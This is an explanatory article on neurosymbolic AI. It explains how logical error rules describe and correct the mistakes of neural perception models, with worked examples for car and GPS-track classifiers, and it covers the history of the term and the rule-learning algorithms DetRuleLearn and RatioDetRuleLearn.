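# Neurosymbolic AI and transparency: describing the errors of neural perception in symbolic languages

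## What it means to describe a perception error in symbols

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic systems such as formal logic, whose statements both people and programs can read. When networks recognise cars, pedestrians or journeys, their errors tend to follow patterns, such as repeatedly confusing the same two categories or occurring in one kind of weather. These patterns can't be read directly from a network's millions of numerical weights. Several groups of researchers therefore propose describing them separately in a symbolic language, for example as a logical rule for when a certain label is wrong, and some argue that this makes the network more transparent.

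### A rule about a car classifier

Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, introduce such rules with a small invented example. A network looks at an image of a car and returns some of the labels ford, toyota, dodge, us and japan. In this toy scheme Fords and Dodges are "us", made in the United States, and Toyotas are "japan". (Toyota does build cars in the United States; the scheme ignores this.) Suppose the network labels one image both toyota and us. At least one of the labels must be wrong, and this rule puts the blame on toyota:

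`error_toyota(X) ← pred_toyota(X) ∧ cond_us(X)`

In words, the label toyota is wrong for X if the network labelled X toyota and the condition us holds for X. X is a variable that stands for whichever image someone is checking. `pred_toyota` is a predicate, a named property that is true or false of an item, and it is true of exactly the images that the network labels toyota. The sign ∧ means "and". The arrow means "if" in one direction only, so the left side follows when everything on the right is true. Nothing follows if any part of the right side is false, so an image labelled toyota but not us may still show a Dodge.

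The general form needs one more sign, ∨, which means "or". A model's label α is wrong if the model predicts α and at least one condition from a list is true:

`error_α(X) ← pred_α(X) ∧ (cond_1(X) ∨ cond_2(X) ∨ …)`

Several rules with one condition each would have the same effect. A condition can be any true-or-false fact about the surroundings, the sensor, the model or the data that come with the image. People design the conditions, and an algorithm searches past data for those associated with errors.

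`cond_us` is easy to misread because its name suggests a fact about the car. Shakarian and colleagues define it as true when us is among the labels that the network returned. If the network recognises a Toyota correctly but places it in the United States by mistake, the rule will wrongly mark the Toyota label as an error. Readers therefore need to know how the terms are defined to understand even a one-line rule.

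### Counting the errors

The network in the example is a perception model, which here means a neural network that turns sensor data into labels. The data can be pictures or something else, such as a GPS track, which might be labeled "bus" or "bicycle".

Take 1,000 photographs, 140 of which show Toyotas, and suppose the model puts the label toyota on 100 of them and is right about 70. (All these numbers are made up for illustration.) Its precision, the share of items with a label that deserve it, is 70 out of 100, or 70%. Its recall, the share of items deserving a label that receive it, is 70 out of 140, or 50%. In the notation of probability, where the upright bar means "given that", f stands for the labels the model returns and gt for the true ones ("ground truth"):

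`precision = P(α ∈ gt | α ∈ f)`

`recall = P(α ∈ f | α ∈ gt)`

Thirty toyota labels are wrong. Suppose 18 of them are on images that also carry the label us. These 18 form an error mode, a recurring kind of mistake that one can describe by the circumstances in which it happens. If two images of real Toyotas also carry both labels, deleting the toyota label from all 20 images leaves 80 toyota labels, 68 of them right, so precision rises to 85%. Recall falls to 68 out of 140, just under 49%, because the deletion also removes two correct labels.

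The rule has its own precision and recall, which are easy to confuse with the model's. Of the 20 labels it flags as errors, 18 are errors, so its precision is 90%. It finds 18 of the 30 errors in total, so its recall is 60%. Researchers in this field treat the rule as a regularity and count how often it holds, although in strict logic its two exceptions make it false.

They can count because the rule is written in a symbolic language, which has a fixed vocabulary, fixed rules of meaning, and statements that a machine can check. A program that applies the rule to the 1,000 photographs will return the same 20 every time. The English sentence "the model is weak on American cars" might refer to those 20, or to every Ford and Dodge in the collection, depending on who reads it.

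All these figures hold for one set of photographs. If the same model is used at night and only 40 of its next 100 toyota labels are right, its precision has fallen from 70% to 40%. The cause is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. The shift can also make a rule less reliable. Shakarian and colleagues therefore make the distribution a variable in their probabilities, so that one can ask whether a condition is still associated with errors in the new data. They expect contradictions between labels to remain a sign of error when the data changes. That seems plausible for toyota and us, which contradict each other whatever the time of day.

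Outside research, people describe error modes in ordinary language. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD (Full Self-Driving), which it has since upgraded to an engineering analysis. NHTSA describes the problem as the system failing, in reduced visibility, to detect that its own performance has degraded and to warn the driver. The file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. In a follow-up request for information, NHTSA gave glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of the circumstances. This description pairs a failure with its circumstances, as an error rule does. Turning it into a rule would require a threshold for what counts as fog, and data on foggy drives where nothing went wrong, because the rule's precision can't be calculated from the nine crashes alone.

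### The case for calling this transparency

The position paper *Metacognitive AI* (Wei, Shakarian and colleagues, 2024) explicitly claims that symbols can make a perception model's errors transparent. It uses "transparency" to mean that symbolic languages can "express information about error modes of a perceptual model". It uses "adaptability" for a second connection between neurosymbolic methods and errors, which is that symbolic knowledge and perception models can detect and correct errors in each other. The paper grew out of a 2023 workshop with funding from the US Army Research Office. Its eight pages contain no experiments, so it does not provide evidence that the transparency claim is true.

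In the car example, the same logical rule can serve both adaptability and transparency. A program that uses the rule to delete labels makes the system more adaptable without anyone having to read it. An engineer who reads the rule and learns that the model's predicted makes and countries contradict each other gains some transparency, even if the labels stay as they are.

The term "metacognitive" in the title comes from psychology. Metacognition is reasoning about one's own mental processes, as when a student senses that an answer is wrong and decides to check it. In AI, the term refers to a part of a system that monitors, and sometimes steers, the part that does the task. Error rules are mostly used for monitoring. Monitoring is not necessarily transparent, though. Shakarian (2026) observes in *Toward Artificial Metacognition* that a neural network that flags another network's errors is as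 much a black box as a person's hunch that something is wrong.

Wei and colleagues divide metacognitive AI into four parts, whose initials spell TRAP, and pair each with a failure. They write an ordinary system as a function f, which maps an input x to an output using learned parameters θ, and add a second function g that examines f.

| Part | Example of a failure | Where g comes in |
|---|---|---|
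| Transparency | A language model falsely accused a professor of sexual harassment | g explains the output of f from that output and the parameters: `g(f(x), θ)` |
| Reasoning | A robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman for 20 feet | f takes the findings of g into account when it decides: `f(x; g(θ))` |
| Adaptation | A reinforcement learning model needed retraining after slight changes to its environment | The assessment by g leads to an adapted model f′: `f′(x; g(f(x), θ))` |
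| Perception | A robot in South Korea took a man for a box and crushed him | g assesses the limits of the system's own sensing, and f uses this next to the input: `f(g(x), x)` |

The paper defines transparency by error modes, but it puts its best example of describing them symbolically, learned error rules, under adaptability, where the explanation of the errors is a "byproduct". The work it cites under transparency either derives a symbolic theory from a network with binary values or matches the activity inside a network to descriptions in a formal logic. Both explain what a network perceived, not its mistakes. This loose classification does little harm to the idea, since one rule can serve both purposes, but it does mean that most of the early work on error rules was intended to improve a model's results and informed readers only incidentally.

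Wei and colleagues exclude some combinations of logic and neural networks from their proposal. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. In Logic Tensor Networks, a well-known neurosymbolic method, and in related work, developers add a penalty to the loss for outputs that break a logical constraint. For the car model, the penalty would apply whenever an image gets both toyota and us. Wei and colleagues exclude these methods because the logic is only one more criterion for the optimiser, much like the standard penalties that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. The trained network's outputs may contradict each other less often, but the training doesn't produce a statement of when the network is still wrong.

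In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish between symbolic parts that stay explicit, which people can inspect while the model is in use, and those that developers fold into the training objective, which people can no longer inspect. They add that an explanation built from explicit symbols is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not show how the network produced those symbols. This limit is severe for error rules. An engineer can learn from the car rule that "toyota" together with "us" usually signals a mistake, but not why the network classified a Dodge as a Toyota.

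The two kinds of method are also less separate than the exclusion suggests. Shakarian and colleagues describe a case in which researchers first learned error rules, which gave a readable description of the model's errors, and then retrained the model with those rules as penalties in the loss.

### Three tests of transparency

People who call an error rule transparent may mean that it is readable, correct or useful. A readable rule lets a person tell when the errors happen. A correct rule predicts where the errors fall, including in data that wasn't used to write it. A useful rule helps people do some task better than they would without it.

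Researchers who study explanation draw similar distinctions. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) distinguished three kinds of evaluation: in a real application, with people on simpler tasks, and by a formal measure without people. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausibility (people find the explanation understandable), faithfulness (it reflects the model's actual computation) and utility (it helps people reach a goal). Plausibility is close to readability, and utility is close to usefulness. For an error rule, correctness is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because the car rule could predict every wrong toyota label without reflecting any of the network's computation.

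A rule can be correct without helping a reader understand the errors it describes. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, a 2026 paper on combining several object detectors, uses rules of the familiar logical form. Each detection comes with a list of 1,024 numbers from inside the detector. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, uses information from that list to estimate the probability of error, and the rule's condition is that this estimate is high enough. The learning procedure keeps only conditions that meet a target for precision, so such a rule may find errors very well, but it amounts to "the label is wrong when the error score is high". The paper presents the absence of "domain semantics" as an advantage because nobody has to supply expert knowledge, but without them a reader can't learn from the rule which circumstances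 cause trouble.

The opposite and more familiar failure is a description that sounds plausible but is false. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, review the explanations that language models give of their own answers and report that people often find them persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Error rules can mislead in a similar way. A rule that blames bad labels on photographs being taken at night would sound sensible to most engineers whether or not it was true. The remedy is to count how often the rule holds on new data. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that the part of a metacognitive system that monitors for errors can itself err, and they list the study of such failures among the open problems.

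Usefulness is the hardest of the three to establish, because it has to be tested with people and against a comparison. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible, counting only decisions that people would not have made otherwise. A readable and correct rule can easily fail that standard, for example because it covers only two photographs in 1,000 or depends on a condition that nobody can observe before the car has to brake. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that an explanation has to be faithful before anyone can safely act on it, and that a faithful one may still be too technical to help.

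Better results from the whole system also don't establish that its error rules are informative to people. Shakarian cites a system that turns text into mathematical equations, in which error rules flagged mistakes with a precision of only 0.488 while the final accuracy reached 0.877. Rules that are wrong about half the time can evidently be useful when rechecking takes little effort. But a more powerful language model did the rechecking, with the rules in its prompt, so the two figures don't show whether an engineer would have learned anything from reading them.

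## Where the term "neurosymbolic AI" comes from

Wei and colleagues, whose position paper links symbolic languages to transparency, date the term "neurosymbolic AI" to the early 2000s, which is at least five years too late. The four references they cite for this claim are from 2020 to 2023, so readers can't easily trace it to an early source. The mistake doesn't affect their proposal, but the older literature is worth knowing because it contains early attempts to state in symbols what a neural network has learned.

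### Uses of the word before 2000

The word "neurosymbolic" was in print by 1995. In *Neurosymbolic Integration*, Lallement, Hilario and Alexandre (1995) observe that symbolic AI and connectionism, the study of neural networks, had each failed to model the full range of human thought. They distinguish two ways of joining them. A unified system does everything with neural networks, including handling symbols, while a hybrid system combines neural models with symbolic ones. That year, Melanie Hilario also contributed "An overview of strategies for neurosymbolic integration" to a workshop in Montreal whose title used the longer expression "connectionist-symbolic integration".

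Somebody may have used the word even earlier. Lallement and colleagues use it in their abstract without defining it, perhaps because they expected readers to know it or be able to work it out. The two papers show that the word was coined no later than 1995.

Researchers at the time used several names for the same thing. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a project coordinated from near Nancy, France, as work on "symbolic-connectionist integration". According to the description, existing systems were small experiments that joined one symbolic and one connectionist model, often by ad hoc means. A few years later, *Hybrid Neural Systems* (McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre, 1999) used both "neurosymbolic systems" and "hybrid systems".

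Wei and colleagues may have meant the full phrase "neurosymbolic AI", which could well be newer than "neurosymbolic integration", or the related term "neural-symbolic". The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats all these spellings as equivalent, and on that view the term dates from 1995 or earlier.

An organised community under the name "neural-symbolic" began to form around the early 2000s. Artur d'Avila Garcez finished a doctorate on logical theories in neural networks at Imperial College London in 2000. Two years later he published the book *Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems* with Krysia Broda and his supervisor, Dov Gabbay. A workshop series on neural-symbolic learning and reasoning started in 2005 at the international AI conference IJCAI in Edinburgh, and has since grown into a separate conference, NeSy.

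### Turning a trained network into rules

McGarry and colleagues explain how symbolic rules and neural networks could make up for each other's weaknesses. Rules that experts write by hand tend to fail on noisy data and unforeseen cases. In one of their examples, an alarm goes off if a temperature is above 70, or above 60 and rising. Further rules are needed for a temperature that is 65 and falling, and for one that is below 60 and rising. Neural networks handle such data better, but their "limited explanation facility" may keep people from using them in some applications.

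One response was to convert rules into neural networks and back. Researchers wrote what they knew as rules, built a network from them, trained it on data and then extracted corrected rules. KBANN, a system that Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published in 1994, is an early example. McGarry and colleagues call such systems "transformational" and consider the ability to insert, refine and extract knowledge their most interesting feature.

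A single artificial neuron is enough to show how extraction works. Suppose it decides whether a GPS track gets the label bus. It receives four true-or-false inputs, adds up the weights of those that are true, and returns bus if the sum is greater than 4. (The neuron and its weights are invented.)

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| `stops_often` | 3 |
| `main_road` | 2 |
| `slow` | 2 |
| `footpath` | −3 |

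Four inputs allow 16 combinations, and a program can try them all. Frequent stops on a main road give 5, which is enough. A slow vehicle on a main road that rarely stops gives only 4. If the track runs along a footpath, the sum can't exceed 4 even when everything else is true. The result is this rule, in which ¬ means "not":

`pred_bus(X) ← stops_often(X) ∧ (main_road(X) ∨ slow(X)) ∧ ¬footpath(X)`

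The rule agrees with the neuron in all 16 cases, including the 13 in which neither returns bus, so anyone who reads the rule knows exactly what the neuron does. This is the earliest form of the claim that symbols can make a neural network transparent, and the claim is true for this one small neuron.

Extracting rules from larger networks is much harder. Every additional input doubles the number of combinations, so 30 inputs already allow more than a billion, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels. A program that can't try every combination has to use a partial search or an approximation, and its rules may then not match the network's output. The rules can also be hard to understand. Those in the example make sense because someone had already named the inputs `slow` and `footpath`. In a larger network, the individual nodes and weights have no conceptual meaning of their own, as McGarry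 and colleagues point out, because what the network has learned is spread over all of them. A reader couldn't tell what a rule about nodes 17 and 42 meant, even if the rule were exact.

Extraction also differs from describing errors. Suppose the neuron labels rubbish lorries as buses because they are slow and stop often. The extracted rule reproduces this mistake without marking it as one, since it covers everything the neuron labels bus, rightly or wrongly. An error rule singles out the mistakes:

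`error_bus(X) ← pred_bus(X) ∧ stops_at_every_house(X)`

To learn this second rule, researchers need tracks with true labels. Extraction doesn't need them because its target is the network's own output. But an error rule doesn't have to account for the network's correct answers, and researchers can write it without looking inside the network. Its condition can also be something the network never received as an input. Researchers check an extracted rule by measuring its agreement with the network, and an error rule by measuring its precision and recall on the network's errors.

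The extracted rule shows an engineer that the lorries get through because none of its conditions separates a lorry from a bus, while the error rule shows only that they get through. Extraction is more informative where it is feasible, but error rules appeal largely because they remain feasible for networks too big to translate.

### Putting the logic into training

Much of the later work ran in the opposite direction, from the rules into the network. In Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, a network's outputs become degrees of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and arithmetic takes the place of the logical signs. The constraint that no car is both a Toyota and American in the toy scheme looks like this, with ∀ for "for every":

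`∀X ¬(toyota(X) ∧ us(X))`

Suppose the network assigns one image 0.9 for toyota and 0.8 for us. A common choice is to multiply for "and", which gives 0.72, and to subtract from 1 for "not", which leaves 0.28. The constraint is mostly false for this image. To judge it over n images with truth degrees a₁ to aₙ, the method can use this formula:

`1 − (((1 − a₁)^p + … + (1 − aₙ)^p) / n)^(1/p)`

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Higher values of p give more weight to the worst violations. If a second image satisfies the constraint to a degree of 0.98, the overall truth is 0.63 for p = 1 and 0.49 for p = 2. Because every step is smooth arithmetic, which it would not be if statements could only be true or false, a program can calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the overall truth, and training can adjust the weights to raise it.

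The constraint does not show which label is wrong. In the example, lowering `us` by 0.1 raises the truth of the constraint by 0.09, while lowering `toyota` by 0.1 raises it by only 0.08. The constraint alone therefore tends to lower `us`, the label with the lower score, slightly more than `toyota`, even if the car is a Dodge. Only the labelled training examples can correct that. Unlike an error rule, which describes the network's actual behaviour, the constraint describes the intended behaviour, which a developer specified in advance.

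Other systems let people inspect the symbols while the model is running. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested one of them, the programming language Scallop. In one task, a network recognises handwritten digits and a short program adds them up. If the digits run from 0 to 2, there are three ways to reach a sum of 2, and the program combines their probabilities. Developers can save computation by limiting the program to the most likely ways. An engineer who gets a wrong sum can check the recognised digits to see which one the network misread.

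Richards and colleagues rank a system as more interpretable if it has such an intermediate representation and a trace of how it reached its answer. They acknowledge that neurosymbolic systems automatically rank above purely neural ones by this criterion. The criterion is a reasonable way to classify designs, but it doesn't measure whether the trace helps anyone.

### A wider label

In a lecture in February 2020, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neurosymbolic systems into six patterns, and his classification became the usual one in the field. *AI Magazine* printed the lecture two years later. In a December 2020 paper, d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb discussed Kautz's classification and described neurosymbolic AI as the third wave of AI, following a symbolic and a neural one.

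| Kautz's notation | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Neuro Symbolic | Symbols such as words go into a network and come out of it | The language model GPT-3 |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program calls on a network | AlphaGo, whose search through possible Go moves uses networks to evaluate positions |
| Neuro ∣ Symbolic | A network turns raw data into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them | The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about images |
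| Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | A symbolic program produces or labels the training data | A network that learns mathematics from the output of algebra software |
| Neuro_Symbolic | Developers build a network from symbolic rules | Logic Tensor Networks |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | A network carries out symbolic reasoning internally | Networks that implement logics of time and possibility |

Error rules fit best under Neuro ∣ Symbolic, since they apply logic to a network's labels. But systems in that class usually reason about the scene in front of the camera, whereas error rules concern the network's reliability. Kautz's patterns classify systems by how their parts connect, regardless of what the symbolic statements are about, so searching the field by pattern will not separate error rules from those systems.

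Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano's review of symbolic explanations of deep learning, which covers January 2017 to June 2025, also has no separate heading for descriptions of errors. Its three headings are extracting knowledge from networks, injecting knowledge into them, and hybrid architectures. The first two are the two directions of the transformational systems of the 1990s.

Little of the field appears to concern self-monitoring. A systematic review of the years 2020 to 2024 selected 167 papers and assigned them to overlapping topics. Learning and inference accounted for 63% of them, explainability and trustworthiness for 28%, and metacognition for 5%, or about eight papers. The review included only work with available code, so the true shares may differ somewhat. Papers on error rules for perception models must have been fewer still, since metacognition is a broader topic.

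Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, cover the literature from 2020 to mid-2026 and organise it by whether combining neural and symbolic methods is meant to improve performance, understandability, reliability or ethics. A paper can count towards several goals, so the 152 papers produce 313 entries. They tag each entry with the kind of evidence behind it, which separates benefits that researchers measured from those they only claimed. This distinction is helpful because definitions of neurosymbolic AI often include interpretability.

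### Do language models with tools qualify?

Three decades after the first papers, researchers still disagree about what the term covers. Shimizu, Hitzler and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where participants chose their own discussion topics. One group set out to define neurosymbolic systems.

In their survey, Mättas and colleagues define neurosymbolic AI strictly. A system must contain symbols with defined rules of meaning, such as logic, a program or a database query, and those rules must directly constrain, check or otherwise take part in training or running the system. A language model that looks something up on the web and summarises it does not qualify, and they classify it as "adjacent context". If the model instead writes a formal query that a database engine executes, the system can qualify.

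A second Dagstuhl seminar, in November 2025, led to a much broader view of neurosymbolic AI. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) accept any computer program as the symbolic part, including one that a language model uses as a tool. They also include causal models, machine learning constrained by physical laws, and DeepMind's systems for games, proofs and protein folding. They call even ordinary industrial software "implicitly neurosymbolic" when hand-written code controls what happens to a network's output.

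The wide view includes many of the most successful AI systems, but a label that fits so many products is not very informative about any of them. The strict view makes an odd distinction between error rules. A rule that deletes labels while the model is running clearly meets the requirements of Mättas and colleagues. The same rule written down for an engineer to read, with no program executing it, probably doesn't, although it may be just as informative. Their survey does have a category for workflows in which people review and revise a system, and the written rule might fit there.

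Under either definition, a system's symbolic part can be fully open to inspection even if its neural part is not. Chiatti and colleagues find this in DeepMind's systems, where people can add rules far more easily than they can get explanations. Their clearest case is AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. A program can check that each proof is correct, but AlphaProof can't explain why it proposed a particular lemma, or intermediate result.

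## How error rules are written and learned, and what can be proved about them

Learning error rules for a network requires the labels it gave to past inputs, the true labels, and a list of conditions that might accompany mistakes. Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, which they call error detection and correction rules (EDCR), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*. They developed it for networks that classify GPS tracks as travel on foot or by bicycle, bus, car or train.

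### Deleting and replacing labels

A detection rule has the same form as the car rule: the label α is wrong if the network predicted it and at least one condition from a list holds. An algorithm selects each label's conditions from a longer list of candidates. When the rule applies to an item, the program deletes the label and marks the item "unknown".

A correction rule supplies a new label β:

`corr_β(X) ← (cond_1(X) ∧ pred_α1(X)) ∨ (cond_2(X) ∧ pred_α2(X)) ∨ …`

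Each bracket pairs a condition with a label from the network, and the rule applies if any one pair holds. For the car network, Shakarian and colleagues give `corr_dodge(X) ← cond_us(X) ∧ pred_toyota(X)`, which changes the label Toyota to Dodge if the network also returned the label `us`. The detection rules run first, and only items that have lost a label can receive a new one.

These simple forms limit what a rule can express. An algorithm can select fog or darkness as a sign of error, but it can't learn that only fog in darkness causes errors unless someone has listed "fog in darkness" as a separate condition. Xi and colleagues leave more complicated rules to future work.

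### Where the conditions come from

The algorithm only selects among candidate conditions that people have written, so it doesn't identify on its own why a network fails. Shakarian and colleagues call designing these conditions "the primary knowledge engineering task".

Xi and colleagues trained a separate yes/no network for each kind of journey and used the networks' outputs as conditions, such as "the car network outputs yes". They also set a speed threshold, based on the highest speeds in the training data, and made exceeding it a condition.

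*Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that give each image a broad label, such as tank, and a narrow one, such as T-72. The candidate conditions for rules about errors in a broad label were all the narrow labels from the same network, all the labels from a second network with a different design, and the answers of yes/no networks. One example rule marks the label tank as wrong if the narrow label is anything other than T-14, T-62, T-64, T-72, T-80 or T-90. The algorithm doesn't need a list of which narrow labels are tanks, because it can pick out the other narrow labels by their association with errors, but a person had to include narrow labels among the candidates.

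The choice of candidate conditions can greatly change the learned rules. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) applies detection rules to equations written by a language model, using three groups of hand-designed conditions based on the number of symbols, their diversity and the complexity of the equation. With all three groups available, the detector found 75% of the errors, but about half of its flags were wrong (a precision of 0.488). With only the complexity group, it found 60% of the errors with a precision of 0.761.

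An error rule cannot include the real cause if nobody listed it. Suppose a dirty lens makes a camera system fail, and the list contains rain but not dirt. The algorithm may select rain because lenses get dirty in wet weather. The resulting rule may predict errors fairly well but lead the engineer to work on the wrong problem.

*Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* removes the need for such expert guesses by computing an error score from the detector's internal numbers. For each label, a program finds three typical points among the detections in the training data. A new detection's score depends on its distances to these points, and each candidate condition tests whether the score reaches a certain threshold.

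### Selecting conditions within a limit on lost recall

Xi and colleagues' algorithm for detection rules, DetRuleLearn, tries to raise the precision of a label while its recall falls by no more than a chosen amount, ε (epsilon). An invented example shows the steps. A network puts the label bus on 1,000 GPS tracks and is right about 800 of them, so its precision is 0.80. The data contain 1,000 real bus journeys, so its recall is also 0.80. An engineer offers four candidate conditions:

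| Condition | True when | Wrong bus labels it covers | Correct bus labels it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `car_net` | A yes/no network for car journeys answers yes | 80 | 40 |
| `too_fast` | The speed is above a threshold | 40 | 5 |
| `few_stops` | The vehicle rarely stops | 90 | 70 |
| `night` | The journey starts after midnight | 30 | 25 |

The engineer sets ε to 0.05. DetRuleLearn converts this into a number of correct labels that the rule may delete, using the formula `ε × N × precision / recall`, where N is the number of items with the label. This is simply ε times the number of items that deserve the label, here 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

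1. It sets aside every condition that would delete more than 50 correct labels. This removes `few_stops`, although it covers the most errors.
2. Of the remaining conditions, it adds the one that covers the most errors, `car_net`.
3. It recalculates what each other condition would contribute. `car_net` already covers 15 of the errors under `too_fast`, so adding `too_fast` brings the totals to 105 errors and 45 correct labels. Adding `night` instead would bring the correct labels to 65, which is too many. The algorithm adds `too_fast`.
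4. Nothing else fits within the limit, so it stops.

The result is this rule:

`error_bus(X) ← pred_bus(X) ∧ (car_net(X) ∨ too_fast(X))`

It covers 150 bus labels, 105 of them wrong. Two numbers summarise it. Its support is the share of the bus labels that it covers, 150 out of 1,000, or 0.15. Its confidence is the share of those 150 that really are errors, 105 out of 150, or 0.70. (Confidence is thus another word for the rule's own precision. It has nothing to do with the confidence score that a network often attaches to a label.)

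In each round, DetRuleLearn maximises the number of errors covered, which is equivalent to maximising support times confidence. Xi and colleagues prove that this product is an upper limit on the gain in precision, provided that the share of labels the rule covers is no larger than the share the network gets wrong. In the example, the limit is 0.105 and the actual gain, calculated below, is 0.088.

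Raising the upper limit on a quantity doesn't always raise the quantity itself. As published, DetRuleLearn keeps adding conditions until no more fit, without checking that each one covers any new errors. If the engineer had offered a fifth condition that covered five more correct labels and no errors, the algorithm would have added it, and both precision and recall would have fallen slightly. One extra line of code can prevent this, but a condition in a long learned rule is not necessarily a sign of error.

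### How good is the selection?

A greedy algorithm takes the best-looking option at each step and never goes back, so it can miss the best combination. The usual way to limit this loss relies on submodularity, the mathematical term for diminishing returns. A quantity is submodular if adding an item to a collection never increases the quantity more than adding the same item to a smaller collection contained in it. For example, `too_fast` covers 40 errors on its own but only 25 new ones after `car_net`, and it could not cover more than 25 new ones if other conditions were also added before it. The number of correct labels that a rule deletes is also submodular.

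DetRuleLearn therefore has to maximise one submodular quantity while keeping another below a limit. *Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints* (Iyer and Bilmes, 2013) studies this problem in general, and Xi and colleagues rely on its guarantee for the greedy procedure. That guarantee is weak, because if at most K conditions fit within the limit together, it ensures only 1/K of the best possible value. By contrast, when the only limit is on the number of items, a greedy algorithm reaches at least 63% of the best value (*Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

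A bad case is easy to construct. Suppose one condition covers 10 errors and 50 correct labels, ten others each cover 9 errors and 5 correct labels, and none of them overlap. If the limit is 50 correct labels, DetRuleLearn takes the first condition, reaches the limit and stops. The other ten together would have covered 90 errors for the same loss of correct labels. The algorithm fails here because it chooses conditions by the number of errors they cover, without considering how many correct labels they cover until it is near the limit.

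Iyer and Bilmes report that typical results in their experiments were much better than the worst case. When the list of candidate conditions is short, engineers can avoid the problem by having a computer try every combination, since 20 conditions allow only about a million. The weak guarantee matters more for long lists, such as those containing every label of several networks.

### Selecting conditions to find as many errors as possible

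Kricheli and colleagues object that DetRuleLearn has the wrong goal for error detection, because it optimises the precision of the network's labels and not the detection of its errors. They replace the goal with F1, a common score that combines precision and recall:

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

F1 is high only if both are high. Here it applies to the rule. The bus rule has a precision of 0.70 and finds 105 of 200 errors, a recall of 0.525, which gives an F1 of 0.60. The same number follows more directly from the counts:

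`F1 = 2 × errors covered / (labels covered + all errors) = 2 × 105 / (150 + 200) = 0.60`

Kricheli and colleagues drop the factor 2 from F1, which doesn't change which rule is best. Because the total number of errors is fixed, this leaves a ratio of two submodular quantities. Their algorithm, RatioDetRuleLearn, does not use ε. It starts with an empty rule and, in each round, adds the remaining condition that would make the rule cover the fewest additional labels per additional error. It discards conditions that would cover no new errors. When no conditions are left, it returns the rule with the highest F1 among all those it has built.

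On the four bus conditions, the algorithm begins with `too_fast`, which covers 45 labels to catch 40 errors, whereas `car_net` covers 120 to catch 80. With plausible overlaps between the conditions, it might continue like this:

| Condition added | Errors covered so far | Correct labels covered so far | F1 of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `too_fast` | 40 | 5 | 0.33 |
| `car_net` | 105 | 45 | 0.60 |
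| `few_stops` | 160 | 105 | 0.69 |
| `night` | 165 | 125 | 0.67 |

It returns the rule with three conditions. This rule finds 160 of the 200 errors, compared with 105 for the shorter rule from DetRuleLearn, but it also covers more than twice as many correct labels. If a program deleted every label it covers, the network's precision would rise to 0.95 and its recall would fall from 0.80 to 0.695. The network's F1 would stay at 0.80, while the shorter rule would raise it to 0.82. The three-condition rule is therefore worse for automatic deletion, but an engineer who only wants to describe when the network fails would probably prefer it.

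The method comes from *Algorithms for Optimizing the Ratio of Submodular Functions* (2016). It is also greedy, and it never removes a condition it has added to the rule. Qian, Shi and colleagues, in *Optimizing Ratio of Monotone Set Functions*, prove that its result is worse than the best ratio by at most a factor equal to the number of items in the best solution. They also construct a case, about documents and search terms, in which it misses the best solution. The formula is the same for error rules, so the case applies to them too. Nine conditions each cover 99 errors and one correct label, and together they cover all 891 errors. A tenth covers 108 errors, 12 from each of the nine, and one further correct label. The algorithm takes the tenth first because it covers the most errors for one false alarm. The other nine then make it redundant, but it stays in the rule. F1 is only slightly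 lower as a result, 0.9944 instead of 0.9950, and the redundant condition may be a bigger problem for someone reading the rule.

### How deletion changes precision and recall

A few counts determine exactly what happens if a program deletes the labels a rule covers. Xi and colleagues derived the first such results, and Shakarian and colleagues restated them in terms of probability. Their proofs don't require conditions, labels and errors to be independent of each other, which they almost never are.

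Write p for the network's precision on a label, s for the rule's support and c for its confidence. In the notation of the earlier formulas, where cond means that the condition holds:

`s = P(cond | α ∈ f)`

`c = P(α ∉ gt | α ∈ f, cond)`

The change in precision is then

`new precision − p = s / (1 − s) × (c − (1 − p))`

The term 1 − p, which Shakarian and colleagues call the residual, is the share of the network's labels that are wrong. In the bus example p is 0.80, so the residual is 0.20, and the formula gives 0.15 / 0.85 × (0.70 − 0.20), or about 0.088. Counting gives the same result. The network gave 1,000 labels, of which 800 were right. The rule deletes 150 labels, of which 45 were right, so 755 of the remaining 850 are right. This raises precision from 0.80 to about 0.888.

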